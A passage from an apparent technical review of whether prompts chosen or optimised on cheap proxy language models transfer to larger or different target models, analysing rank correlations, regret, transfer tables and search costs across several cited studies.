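For the invented prompts A, B and C, the proxy's ranking is C, B, A and the target's is B, C, A, so the rank totals are 6 for A and 3 each for B and C. This gives an S of 6 and a W of 0.75, which converts to 0.5, matching the earlier Spearman correlation. Cao and colleagues report an average W of 0.238 for their seven models, which converts to (7 × 0.238 − 1) / 6, or about 0.11.

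A proxy with a correlation of 0.11 would be nearly useless for choosing a paraphrase, but noise must have lowered the correlation somewhat. Each ranking comes from responses to a single request, whereas an evaluator choosing a prompt template averages over many questions. Du and colleagues found that even with 50 questions per prompt, repeated rankings on the same model often agreed only moderately. Cao and colleagues do not report the reliability of their scores. If it were 0.22, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.11, so the true agreement could be anywhere from poor to fairly good.

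They also looked for ways to identify good wordings without running them. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, had no consistent relation to performance, and Leidinger and colleagues found the same. Asking a model which of two wordings would give the better response did not work well either. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters picked the right one 53 per cent of the time, and 59 per cent when the choice was between its best and worst wordings.

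### Changing size and changing family

A developer can often use a small model from the target's own family as the proxy, so it matters whether the disagreement comes from size or family. Perez and colleagues and Lu and colleagues compared only GPT models, which differed in size and, between GPT-2 and GPT-3, in generation. Lu and colleagues found the correlation of 0.05 between two sizes of GPT-3, so a change of family cannot explain it. Schick and Schütze varied both size and family and still found high correlations.

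Cao and colleagues report W for subsets of their models and conclude that models from one family agree more than the whole group does. But W depends partly on the number of models, which varies between subsets. Converting each W to an average Spearman correlation removes most of the difference in agreement.

| Models | Number | Kendall's W | Average Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, three sizes | 3 | 0.443 | 0.16 |
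| Gemma, two sizes | 2 | 0.548 | 0.10 |
| Llama, Gemma and Mistral, all about 7 billion parameters | 3 | 0.401 | 0.10 |
| All models | 7 | 0.238 | 0.11 |

The Gemma models have the highest W in the table, but after correcting for chance they agree no more than the others. The worst wordings need the same correction. The two Gemma models shared a worst wording on 13 per cent of requests, but with 11 wordings they would do so by chance on 9 per cent. All three Llama models shared one on 2 per cent, compared with about 0.8 per cent by chance. Models from the same family may agree slightly more, but these results are weak evidence for that.

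Leidinger and colleagues tested OPT, a family of open models from Meta, and OPT-IML, a version trained further to follow instructions, each at 1.3 and 30 billion parameters. They also tested a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, which allows a comparison across families at equal size. The table uses their published averages for prompts that differ only in the modal verb (can, could, may, might, must, should or would) on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. Each verb counts as a configuration, and the selected verb is the one with the highest average on the proxy.

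| Proxy | Target | Dataset | Spearman | Regret on target, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | OPT 30B | SST-2 | 0.54 | 8.9 |
| OPT 1.3B | OPT 30B | IMDB | 0.68 | 1.3 |
| OPT-IML 1.3B | OPT-IML 30B | SST-2 | -0.46 | 0.6 |
| OPT-IML 1.3B | OPT-IML 30B | IMDB | -0.50 | 1.1 |
| LLaMA 30B | OPT 30B | SST-2 | -0.46 | 8.9 |
| LLaMA 30B | OPT 30B | IMDB | 0.21 | 2.8 |

With seven verbs, chance alone could produce any of these correlations. The regrets are more informative. On SST-2, the verbs ranked in roughly the same order on the small and large OPT models, but the small model's best verb, "would", scored 74.0 per cent on the large model, where "must" scored 82.9. That was worse than picking a verb at random. The small OPT-IML model's order on SST-2 was closer to the reverse of the large model's, but using its best verb lost only 0.6 points, because the large OPT-IML model scored between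 92.3 and 92.9 per cent with every verb. On that dataset, the large model's sensitivity to wording mattered more than how well the small model predicted the order. On IMDB, the large OPT-IML model's scores varied by almost 4 points, and the regret was only 1.1 because the small model's best verb, "must", happened to come third of the seven.

### Reasoning models and newer generations

*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* tests 58 prompts on six models. Magistral, Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The others are Gemma 3, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1-mini (called 4o-mini in the paper's abstract). Each model rated the quality of 2,780 journal articles from their titles and abstracts, and each prompt's score was the Spearman correlation between the model's ratings and one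 expert's. For each pair of models, the study then calculated the Pearson correlation between the prompts' scores on one model and their scores on the other. Pearson correlations compare the scores themselves rather than their ranks.

Across the 15 pairs of the six models, the median correlation is 0.25, and four correlations are negative. The highest is 0.52, between DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. Their shared origin may explain this, because the study used the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, which is a Qwen model further trained on R1's output. Magistral's correlations with DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 are 0.33 and 0.25. These three reasoning models agree with each other somewhat more than the typical pair does, but three pairs are too few to attribute this to reasoning.

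The lowest correlation, -0.68, is between Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1-mini. Prompts that told the model to base its rating on the title and abstract were among Gemma 3's worst and GPT-4.1-mini's best. Choosing a prompt for either model by its score on the other would probably have been worse than choosing at random.

Noise probably weakens some of the other correlations. DeepSeek R1's results ranged only from 0.185 to 0.257 across all 58 prompts, and every model except Gemma 3 rated each article once per prompt. The five open models are also broadly similar in size, so most of these pairs compare model families and provide little evidence about moving from a small model to a large one.

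For ratings, an evaluator can also average over prompts instead of choosing one. The study averaged each article's ratings over all 58 prompts, and the average beat the best single prompt on the five models other than Gemma 3. With Qwen3, the correlation with the expert rose from 0.326 to 0.433. Some of the improvement may come simply from averaging 58 ratings, regardless of which prompts produced them. Averaging also takes 58 runs per article on the target model, which is the computation a proxy is meant to avoid.

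*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) compares three prompts on older and newer models from the same company, using GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. The prompts are the bare question, a request to think step by step, and a longer prompt called "Sculpting". Sculpting also asks for step-by-step work, but tells the model to act as "a pure mathematical reasoning engine", to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, and to avoid outside common sense. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

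| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini, 100 problems | GPT-4o, 100 problems | GPT-5, 100 problems | GPT-5, 1,317 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 86 | 88 | 97 | 94.00 |
| Step by step | 91 | 93 | 99 | 96.36 |
| Sculpting | 93 | 97 | 97 | 94.00 |

The prompts rank in the same order on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, with Sculpting first, so the smaller model would have been a perfect proxy for the larger one. Neither would have worked well as a proxy for GPT-5, where Sculpting does no better than the bare question across the full benchmark and has a regret of 2.36 points.

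Khan calls this reversal the "Prompting Inversion" and suggests that the rules stop a mid-level model from adding assumptions but make a stronger one read too literally. In one problem, Ben's iPhone is "two times older" than Suzy's, which is a year old. GPT-5 took this to mean twice as old when given the step-by-step prompt, but with Sculpting it added two years to the age of Suzy's phone.

The results show fairly clearly that Sculpting was not the best prompt for GPT-5, but they are weaker evidence that it was the best for the older models. GPT-5 made 48 errors with the step-by-step prompt and 79 with Sculpting, a difference of almost three standard errors even before accounting for the fact that both prompts were tested on the same problems. On GPT-4o, Sculpting led by four problems in a hundred. Even if the prompts gave different results only on those four, one prompt or the other would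 win all four by luck one time in eight. On GPT-4o-mini, Sculpting led by two problems.

Khan tested one benchmark, ran each combination once, and ran the full set only on GPT-5. The benchmark is also nearly saturated, so even the worst of the three prompts loses little. The model Khan calls GPT-5 may not have been GPT-5, because Khan gives its version name as a preview dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5. Khan concludes that assumptions of transfer between models of different capability are "invalid", but three prompts are far too few to establish that. The step-by-step request beat the bare question on all three models, so someone choosing between those two prompts could have tested them on any of the models and made the same choice.

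### Very different prompts and close paraphrases

The variety of the prompts may help explain why Schick and Schütze found high correlations and Cao and colleagues found low ones. The true correlation between two models is the share of the variance in true scores that comes from configuration effects rather than interactions. Close paraphrases have small configuration effects, because nothing makes one of them better in general. They can still interact with particular models, so the correlation can be low.

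Suppose the interactions between prompts and models have a standard deviation of 3 points. If the prompts' general quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation is 1² / (1² + 3²), or 0.1. If the evaluator adds much better and much worse prompts, raising the standard deviation of quality to 6 points, the correlation becomes 6² / (6² + 3²), or 0.8, even though the models and the size of the interactions haven't changed. A correlation from one study therefore applies only to sets of prompts whose quality varies by a similar amount.

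Schick and Schütze's high correlations probably owe much to the bare blanks and stray punctuation, which scored too low for anyone to choose. The correlations do not show whether the full questions, which did best, ranked in the same order on each model. An evaluator could reasonably use a proxy to choose the kind of prompt and then test a few wordings of that kind on the target. If wording has little effect on the target's scores, the second step may not be worth the money.

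Varying the prompts more raises the correlation between two models' scores only if the better kinds of prompt are better on both models. Chain of thought was very different from the default prompt, but results on small models were still misleading about its effect on larger ones. Khan's prompts also differ in kind, and their order changed on GPT-5. The effect of chain of thought depends on whether a model can carry out intermediate steps correctly, and the effect of Khan's prompts depends on whether it needs rules to stop it from making things up. Both of these change with capability, and a much weaker proxy is most likely to be misleading about differences that depend on capability.

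### Differences that come from scoring

Some prompts appear to work badly because the scoring method misses correct answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, ran 12 prompt templates on seven models and six benchmarks and scored most of the results in two ways. The first method used fixed rules that compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options in multiple-choice questions. For most open questions, the rules extracted an answer from the text and matched it with the correct one. In the second method, a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether the response meant the same as the correct answer.

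On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under the fixed rules ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was about half a point. If the judged scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of 12 templates would beat the average by less than a point, and there would be little reason to spend money on choosing a template.

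Hua and colleagues also report rank correlations, which measure how similar the ranking of the models is from one template to another. They did not report how similar the ranking of the templates is from one model to another, which is what matters when choosing a prompt by proxy. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation for the same four open models rose from 0.30 under the rules to 0.92 under the judge. But a well-made set of rules can work as well as a judge. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the correlation was about 0.96 under both, because the rules there recognised equivalent mathematical expressions.

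Average scores can stay stable across prompts while results on individual questions change. Human annotators checked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the answers were consistently right or consistently wrong for only 52 per cent of the questions, but the gains and losses largely cancelled in the average. An evaluator who needs a particular hard task solved may therefore still have a reason to try several wordings.

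Rigid scoring can mislead an evaluator even if the proxy and the target share a scorer. A template may score better on the proxy because it makes that model answer in a form the scorer accepts, and this advantage disappears if the target uses that form anyway. Khan's scoring program, for example, first looks for the words "Final Answer:", which only the Sculpting prompt requests. For most other responses it takes the last number in the text, and Khan had already found that this could turn "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)" into 40. Some of Sculpting's lead on the older models could come from the "Final Answer:" label.

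Scoring doesn't explain all the disagreement. Cao and colleagues used a language model as the judge and still found weak agreement between rankings, although noise may account for much of the disagreement. Vera Zúñiga's experiment avoided scoring. It gives a small model two random tokens (words or pieces of words), adds the model's most likely next token, and repeats with the latest two tokens until the output settles into a pattern. Putting the same nine-token text in front of the input raised the share of runs that ended in one endlessly repeated token from 21 to 98 per cent for Falcon3-1B-Base, but cut it from 51 per cent to zero for Qwen1.5-1.8B. No answers were scored, so the difference came from the models themselves. However, the test is very different from any real task, and in four of the six models this kind of repetition disappeared when the model was given 16 tokens instead of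 two.

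## Prompts optimised on one model and tried on others

A prompt optimiser writes and revises prompts based on one model's results, so the finished prompt may depend on quirks of that model. To check for this, researchers optimise a prompt on each of several source models, run every finished prompt on every target model, and compare the results in a transfer table.

### Reading a transfer table

Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can Discrete Information Extraction Prompts Generalize Across Language Models?*, made such a table for 15 models with between 60 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The models had to complete facts from LAMA, the benchmark Perez and colleagues also used. The optimiser, AutoPrompt, builds a string of five tokens. It uses the model's gradients (calculations of how changes to the input would affect the output) to find promising replacements for each token,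 then keeps the replacement that works best on training facts. The resulting prompts are usually unreadable. The table below shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Target | Manual prompts | Prompts from BERT-base | Prompts from T5-large | Target's own prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 35.8 | 47.0 | 26.4 | 49.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 31.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 44.1 |
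| T5-base | 24.4 | 29.3 | 26.6 | 39.6 |
| T5-large | 28.2 | 32.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 17.0 | 18.3 | 13.1 | 15.4 |

Prompts optimised on BERT-base beat the manual prompts on all five target models, including by 11.2 points on BERT-large and 4.1 on T5-large. But prompts optimised on T5-large did 9.4 points worse than the manual ones on BERT-large.

Oved and colleagues use "target regret" for the number of points a model loses from using a prompt optimised on another model instead of one optimised on itself. For prompts from BERT-base, target regret was 2.5 points on BERT-large and 9.7 on T5-large. It was negative on GPT-2 XL, where the prompts AutoPrompt found using that model scored lower than the manual prompts and 2.9 points lower than the prompts from BERT-base.

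A drop in score from the source model to the target model may only reflect a weaker target, as with the drops that Leidinger and colleagues reported. Prompts optimised on BERT-base scored 50.1 per cent on BERT-base and 18.3 per cent on GPT-2 XL, but no other prompts in the table scored higher on GPT-2 XL.

A transfer table that includes a default prompt is a good test of whether gains carry over to other models. It tests whether the ranking of the winning prompts carries over, but not the ranking of all the prompts tried, because it leaves out those that each search rejected.

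### An old dispute about direction

Two early studies reached different conclusions about whether prompts transfer better from small models to large ones or the reverse. In *RLPROMPT*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to choose prompt tokens one at a time for RoBERTa and GPT-2 models, rewarding it when the prompt produced the correct label. They reported that prompts from small models worked as well or better on larger ones, while prompts from large models lost much of their accuracy on smaller ones. They suggested learning prompts on small models to save compute, then using them on large ones.

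Their description compares each prompt's score on the target model with its score on the source model. On film reviews, prompts from the small GPT-2 scored 80.5 per cent on that model and 83.8 on the large GPT-2, but this was still 4.3 points below the large model's own prompts, which scored 88.1. In the other direction, the large model's prompts scored 69.6 per cent on the small model, a drop of 18.5 points. The small model's own prompts scored only 80.5, so borrowing accounted for 10.9 points of that drop.

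Within the two families, prompts scored an average of 6.8 points lower than the target model's own prompts across the nine upward moves and 4.6 points lower across the nine downward moves, the opposite of the reported pattern. Without the distilled models, which are compressed versions and the smallest in each family, the average drops were 3.7 points for upward moves and 5.3 for downward moves, so the direction of the difference depends on whether those two models are included. These averages treat the rows of the published heatmap as the source models, as its axis labels do. The caption reverses the source and target models, but the text's example of a prompt moving from RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large fits the labels.

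These results include better evidence that gains can transfer from smaller to larger models. On RoBERTa-large, a manual prompt scored 82.8 per cent, prompts learned on RoBERTa-base scored 89.9, and RoBERTa-large's own prompts scored 90.7. Prompts from the smaller, distilled RoBERTa scored only 77.2, worse than the manual prompt.

*Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) reports a result in the opposite direction. The method starts with an ordinary prompt, such as "Name two ways to aerate soil", and collects 100 responses from a model. It then searches for a different string that makes those responses as likely as possible. For the soil prompt it found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". The paper measures success by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two prompts give the model the same probabilities for every possible output.

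They ran this search on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Strings found on larger models worked well on smaller ones, but strings found on smaller models did worse on larger ones. The reported measure divides the divergence on the new model by the divergence on the original one. It has the same weakness as the comparison in *RLPROMPT*, because it doesn't show how much closer an imitation found on the new model would have been.

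The two searches also had different aims, which may explain the conflict. One looked for strings that produce the right label, which can change many other probabilities, while the other looked for evil twins, which have to reproduce the whole pattern of output. Both methods produced unreadable text, so unreadability can't explain the conflict.

Rakotonirina and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. AutoPrompt also searches with gradients and produces strange strings, but it optimises for correct answers, as Deng and colleagues did. Prompts optimised on larger models lost more accuracy on other models, relative to those models' own prompts, and the correlation between source size and loss was 0.6. This is closer to Deng and colleagues' result. But with only 15 source models, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from about 0.13 to 0.85, and the measure averages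 over all targets, both larger and smaller than the source.

A second experiment by Melamed and colleagues also supports this explanation. They took 100 strings found on Vicuna-7B and had GPT-4 judge whether models' responses to them answered the original prompts. The strings earned the top rating 71 times on Vicuna-7B, 64 times on Vicuna-13B, 62 on GPT-4 and 75 on Gemini Pro. When an adequate answer was enough, the strings lost little effectiveness on larger models, although they earned the top rating only 36 times on Claude 3 Haiku. However, this search started from readable prompts that GPT-4 had suggested, whereas the Pythia search started from arbitrary tokens. None of these studies changed only the aim of the search, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

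Both results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are old and mostly tiny by current standards, and most recent optimisers produce readable instructions or select worked examples.

### Ranking five prompts on five models

*PMPO* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that writes readable prompts. The method hides one part of a prompt at a time and measures how the probability of the correct answers changes. The model then rewrites the prompt using these measurements and some of the questions it did worst on, and the method keeps the version that makes the correct answers most likely.

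They optimised a separate prompt on each of five models for Navigate, a task in which the model must say whether a series of movements ends at the starting point. Each row below gives one target model's accuracy, in per cent, with each of the five prompts.

| Target | Qwen 0.5B's prompt | DeepSeek 1.5B's prompt | LLaMA 8B's prompt | Qwen 14B's prompt | Qwen 32B's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
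| Qwen 0.5B | 58.0 | 56.8 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 61.2 | 77.2 | 70.0 | 64.0 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 8B | 70.8 | 79.2 | 80.0 | 85.2 | 86.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 91.2 | 94.8 | 89.6 | 96.0 | 95.6 |
| Qwen 32B | 97.2 | 94.8 | 95.2 | 97.2 | 98.0 |

Zhao and colleagues concluded that prompts from large models often do worse on small ones, and that prompts consistently perform best on the model they came from. LLaMA is an exception to both claims, scoring 86.0 per cent with the prompt from Qwen 32B and 80.0 with its own. DeepSeek's results support the first claim most clearly. It scored 77.2 per cent with its own prompt and 58.4 with Qwen 32B's.

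They did not publish rank correlations, but these can be calculated from the scores. The first step is to rank the five prompts on each model, giving tied prompts the average of their positions.

| Prompt from | Rank on Qwen 0.5B | Rank on DeepSeek 1.5B | Rank on Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 1.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| LLaMA 8B | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen 14B | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
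| Qwen 32B | 1.5 | 5 | 1 |

Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation between two columns of ranks. For each prompt, subtract the average rank of 3 in both columns and multiply the two differences. The sum of these products, divided by the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squared differences, is the correlation:

Qwen 0.5B and Qwen 32B: 5.25 / √(9.5 × 9.5) = 0.55

DeepSeek 1.5B and Qwen 32B: −9.5 / √(10 × 9.5) = −0.97

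LLaMA 8B and Qwen 14B have correlations of 0.56 and 0.46 with Qwen 32B, the largest model. The smallest model correlates with Qwen 32B about as well as these two do, although they are 16 and 28 times its size. DeepSeek ranks the prompts in almost exactly the reverse order.

These results cover only five prompts on one task, and two unrelated rankings of five items have a correlation of 0.5 or more over a fifth of the time. Qwen 32B's scores are also very close together. All the scores are multiples of 0.4 points, which suggests that the test had 250 questions. If so, only eight questions separate Qwen 32B's best prompt from its worst. Qwen 0.5B's ranking is doubtful because the task has two possible answers and the model's scores of 46 to 58 per cent are near what guessing would give.

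An evaluator using a proxy wouldn't have the prompt optimised on Qwen 32B, because a proxy is meant to avoid a search on the target. Without that prompt, the correlation between Qwen 0.5B and Qwen 32B falls from 0.55 to 0.21. Yet an evaluator who picked the top-scoring prompt on Qwen 0.5B, LLaMA or Qwen 14B would still get one that scores 97.2 per cent on Qwen 32B, the best result among the remaining four. Using DeepSeek as the proxy would lead to DeepSeek's own prompt, which scores 94.8 per cent. The ranking on DeepSeek is almost the reverse of the ranking on Qwen 32B, but the regret is only 2.4 points because Qwen 32B does well with every prompt.

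The grid has no default prompt, so it can't show whether gains transfer. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues took prompts optimised on Qwen 32B and tried them on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o. Accuracy on Navigate improved for all three. This is evidence that gains transfer from an open model to other companies' models, though again on one task.

### Chess prompts on newer models

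*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* tests newer models and does include a default prompt, a one-sentence instruction to find the best move. The researchers ran up to six optimisers three times on each of eight models. They then took one prompt from each of seven models and tested it on the other models. They took none from the eighth, GPT-5.6 Luna, because its highest-scoring prompt was the default.

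The prompt beat the target model's default in 31 of the 49 pairs of source and target, did worse in 16 and matched it in two. Borrowing a prompt was therefore more likely to help than to hurt, but the pairs are not independent tests, because each prompt appears in seven of them. Two of the prompts had very different results.

One prompt was optimised on Jev 1.13, which chooses from a list of legal moves instead of writing an answer. Jev solved only 7.3 per cent of the puzzles with the default prompt. The optimised prompt helped all seven other models, by 0.18 to 3.10 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained the most, rising from 14.5 to 17.6 per cent. The best optimiser averaged 16.3 per cent when run directly on DeepSeek. This comparison somewhat favours Jev's prompt, because it was the best of many runs and the 16.3 is an average of three.

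The other prompt came from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which gained more from optimisation than any other model. Its best optimiser raised its accuracy from 26.3 to 33.9 per cent on average. But its prompt lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. Of the 35 pairs that involve neither Jev's prompt nor Flash Lite's, 11 (just under a third) did worse than the default.

Both source models would have been attractive proxies because of their low price. Jev was the cheapest model in the study, and Flash Lite cost less per call than five of the seven others, so its prompt must have hurt at least three more expensive models. Flash Lite's prompt had produced the larger gain on its source model, which would have given an evaluator with only the source-model results more reason to trust it, but the size of that gain did not indicate whether it would transfer.

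The researchers chose the prompts by their scores on the same 559 puzzles they used to measure transfer. This inflates the gains on the source models, and it may inflate the gains on other models if a prompt happened to suit those puzzles. The researchers provide scripts for making new puzzles, which would allow a fairer test.

### Why an improvement may not carry over

Many optimisers improve a prompt through a series of edits, so a gain is more likely to transfer if the same edits have similar effects on both models. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (*Surrogate Fidelity*, 2026) measured something close to this on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They deleted one sentence at a time from inputs in BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and recorded how far each deletion moved a model towards yes or no.

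For the typical pair of models, the squared correlation between the effects of these deletions was 0.45. For deletions of single words, it was 0.17. The models agreed more closely on the answers to the full questions, with a squared correlation of 0.72. Much of that higher agreement came from telling the yes questions from the no questions, and it largely disappeared within each group.

Noise explains little of the disagreement about deletions, because repeated measurements suggested that a squared correlation of at least 0.91 was possible. Agreement varied greatly between pairs of models. It was 0.83 for two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama and 0.56 for Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed poorly with every other model, including the larger Qwens, so a very small model from the target's family may be a poor guide to which edits matter.

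This is indirect evidence about prompt transfer. Many of the deletions removed facts from the passage, whereas an optimiser usually changes instructions or examples. Chlenski and colleagues also measured effects on individual questions, and these effects could partly cancel out in a prompt's average score. Still, models' lower agreement about single words fits the earlier finding that they often disagree about close paraphrases.

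Some edits fail to transfer because they are too specific. In *No Loss, No Gain*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that prompts accumulate instructions for particular training questions as a search goes on. To counter this, their optimiser, GRACE, has a language model merge repeated instructions and replace narrow ones with more general advice after five failed revisions in a row. They report that prompts optimised this way on DeepSeek-V3 transferred better to other models than prompts from rival methods did.

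However, a prompt stripped of details that suit particular questions may still contain details that suit a particular model, so even a short prompt may not transfer well. In the chess study, the prompts from Flash Lite's best optimiser averaged 930 characters, about 78 per cent of which were worked examples. Those from Jev's best optimiser were more than twice as long on average and contained longer chess instructions. General advice about chess may transfer better than examples that happened to help one model, but this comparison is too small to tell.

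Another remedy is to search with two models. Rakotonirina and colleagues changed AutoPrompt so that one model proposed replacement tokens and another chose between them. When BERT-base proposed and T5-large chose, the resulting prompts averaged 29.5 per cent accuracy over the 15 targets, compared with 26.9 for prompts from BERT-base alone and 18.9 for those from T5-large alone. The two-model prompts also contained a higher proportion of real English words.

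The benefit extended to BART-large, a model not used in the search, where accuracy rose to 33.7 per cent from 26.7 with BERT-base's prompts. On RoBERTa-large the gain was less than a point, and on BERT-large accuracy fell from 47.0 to 40.5. The results also depended heavily on which models were paired. When T5-large proposed prompts and GPT-2 medium chose among them, accuracy averaged only 16.0 per cent across all target models, worse than using either model alone.

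## Searching on a cheap model for a prompt to run on a dearer one

Oved and colleagues also divide a prompt search between two models, but to save money. The cheap model answers the questions, and the strong one, called the reflector, only rewrites the prompt. They compare this with a search in which the target model does both.

### The search loop

Their optimiser is GEPA, from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*. It begins with a bare prompt, such as "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query", and repeats five steps:

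1. Pick a prompt from the pool of candidates. Only prompts with the best score so far on at least one validation question are eligible, and those that lead on more questions have a better chance.
2. Run the answering model on a few training questions with that prompt.
3. Give the reflector the answers, the scores and any comments from the scorer, such as an error message, and have it rewrite the prompt.
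4. Run the answering model on the same few questions with the new prompt, and discard the prompt if the score hasn't improved.
5. Otherwise add the new prompt to the pool and run it on every validation question.

During the search, GEPA keeps prompts that are good at different things. On four tasks with Qwen3-8B, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, while always editing the current best prompt raised it by 6.1. When the search budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

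Most of the work is in the last step, as the cost equation of Oved and colleagues shows:

search cost ≈ (K × N + 2 × A × b) × cost of an answer + A × cost of a rewrite

Here A is the number of rewrites, K is the number that reach full validation, N is the number of validation questions, and b is the number of questions in the small test. Suppose the reflector writes 40 rewrites, 10 of them reach full validation on 300 questions, and the small test has three questions. The search then needs 3,240 answers but only 40 rewrites.

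In the actual runs, answering used over 96 per cent of the tokens, and rewriting never made up more than 5 per cent of the calls. But a strong reflector costs far more per token, so it typically accounted for about 27 per cent of the cost of a cheap search.

### Forty-eight comparisons

The experiment covers four tasks and eleven models. HotpotQA has questions that require information from more than one document, IFBench has requests with strict rules about the form of the answer, LiveBench-Math has competition problems, and HoVer requires finding the documents needed to check a claim. Each search ran three times with different random seeds. The table counts how often the prompt found on the cheap model scored at least as well on the target model as the prompt found on the target itself. The last column gives the average difference between the two scores, as a percentage of the score with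 the target's own prompt.

| Answering model | Reflector | Targets | Equal or better | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 | GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 of 8 | +1.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 8 | +3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 of 8 | +1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Luna | 12 of 12 | +4.4% |
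| Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.5 | GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 of 12 | +3.2% |

Searching on the cheap model matched or beat searching on the target model itself in 36 of 48 comparisons. The resulting prompts did 2.8 per cent better on average (95 per cent interval 1.3 to 4.4), with individual results ranging from 6.1 per cent worse to 17.9 per cent better.

The interval is probably too narrow, because the comparisons aren't independent. They reuse 20 cheap searches and 20 full ones, counting the three runs of each as one. If a target's own search goes badly, every cheap prompt compared with its result looks good. On HotpotQA, Luna scored 50.4 per cent with its own prompt and 52.2 with one from GPT-4.1-mini's own search. All three cheap prompts beat Luna's own, by 3.6 to 9.0 points. Without the largest of those gains, the average for the first row of the table falls from +1.0 to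 −1.4 per cent. Oved and colleagues also report that an average giving less weight to the noisier comparisons is slightly below zero. The evidence therefore supports rough parity more than an advantage for the cheap prompts.

The evidence that gains transfer is stronger. The prompt found on the cheap model beat the starting prompt in 47 of the 48 comparisons, sometimes by a large margin because the starting prompt was so bare. On HotpotQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 23.4 to 58.0 per cent. The benchmark requires an exact match, and with the starting prompt the model often gave answers that were too long, so much of that gain may come from answering in the right form.

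Compared with the most expensive full search on each task, the cheap searches cost 5.6 to 14 times less in the first two rows and 25 to 54 times less in the Gemini row, where both targets write long chains of reasoning for every answer. GPT-4.1-mini's own search cost only about two to four times as much as the cheap searches with GPT-4.1-nano. The searches with Qwen3-8B cost at most $2 a run, excluding the cost of running Qwen itself.

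### The baseline had a weaker reflector

In the main comparison, the full search uses Haiku both as the answering model and as the reflector, which rewrites the prompt. The cheap search uses a weaker answering model but a better reflector, Sonnet 5. To separate the effects of these two changes, Oved and colleagues ran all four combinations of answering model and reflector on IFBench and tested the resulting prompts on Haiku.

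| Answering model | Reflector | Score on Haiku | Cost of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Haiku | 39.5 | $1.95 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Sonnet 5 | 54.6 | $3.11 |
| Haiku | Haiku | 47.1 | $22.17 |
| Haiku | Sonnet 5 | 56.0 | $28.52 |

The cheap search leads by 7.5 points in the headline comparison, between the second and third rows, but that lead came from the reflector. When both searches use Sonnet 5 as the reflector, the cheap search trails by 1.4 points. With three runs of each, a gap that small could easily be chance, so the cheap answering model lost little or nothing, though it did not improve the prompt either.

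They also repeated the experiment on two tasks with MIPROv2, an optimiser that searches over combinations of instructions and worked examples. The cheap searches had the best average on seven of the eight combinations of task and target, and tied on the eighth. But in the full searches, the model that answered also proposed the instructions, so this result has the same problem.

The distinction matters most for frontier models. The targets in the study were mid-priced models, and none cost more per token than its reflector. If the target is the strongest model available, a search run directly on it will already have the strongest reflector, so the relevant comparison is 54.6 with 56.0. That is still a good result for about a ninth of the price, but it comes from one task and one target.

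Sonnet 5 was the only target as expensive as its reflector, because it was also the reflector. There was no full search on Sonnet 5, so the regret there is unknown. On LiveBench-Math, Sonnet 5 scored 61.1 per cent with the cheap search's prompt, 63.5 with the starting prompt and 66.0 with a prompt from a search on Haiku.

The IFBench experiment also shows that the cheap model's scores can be misleading. On GPT-4.1-nano, the prompts written by Haiku averaged 41.2 and those written by Sonnet 5 averaged 40.2. An evaluator who relied on those scores would have chosen Haiku's prompts and lost 15.1 points on the target.

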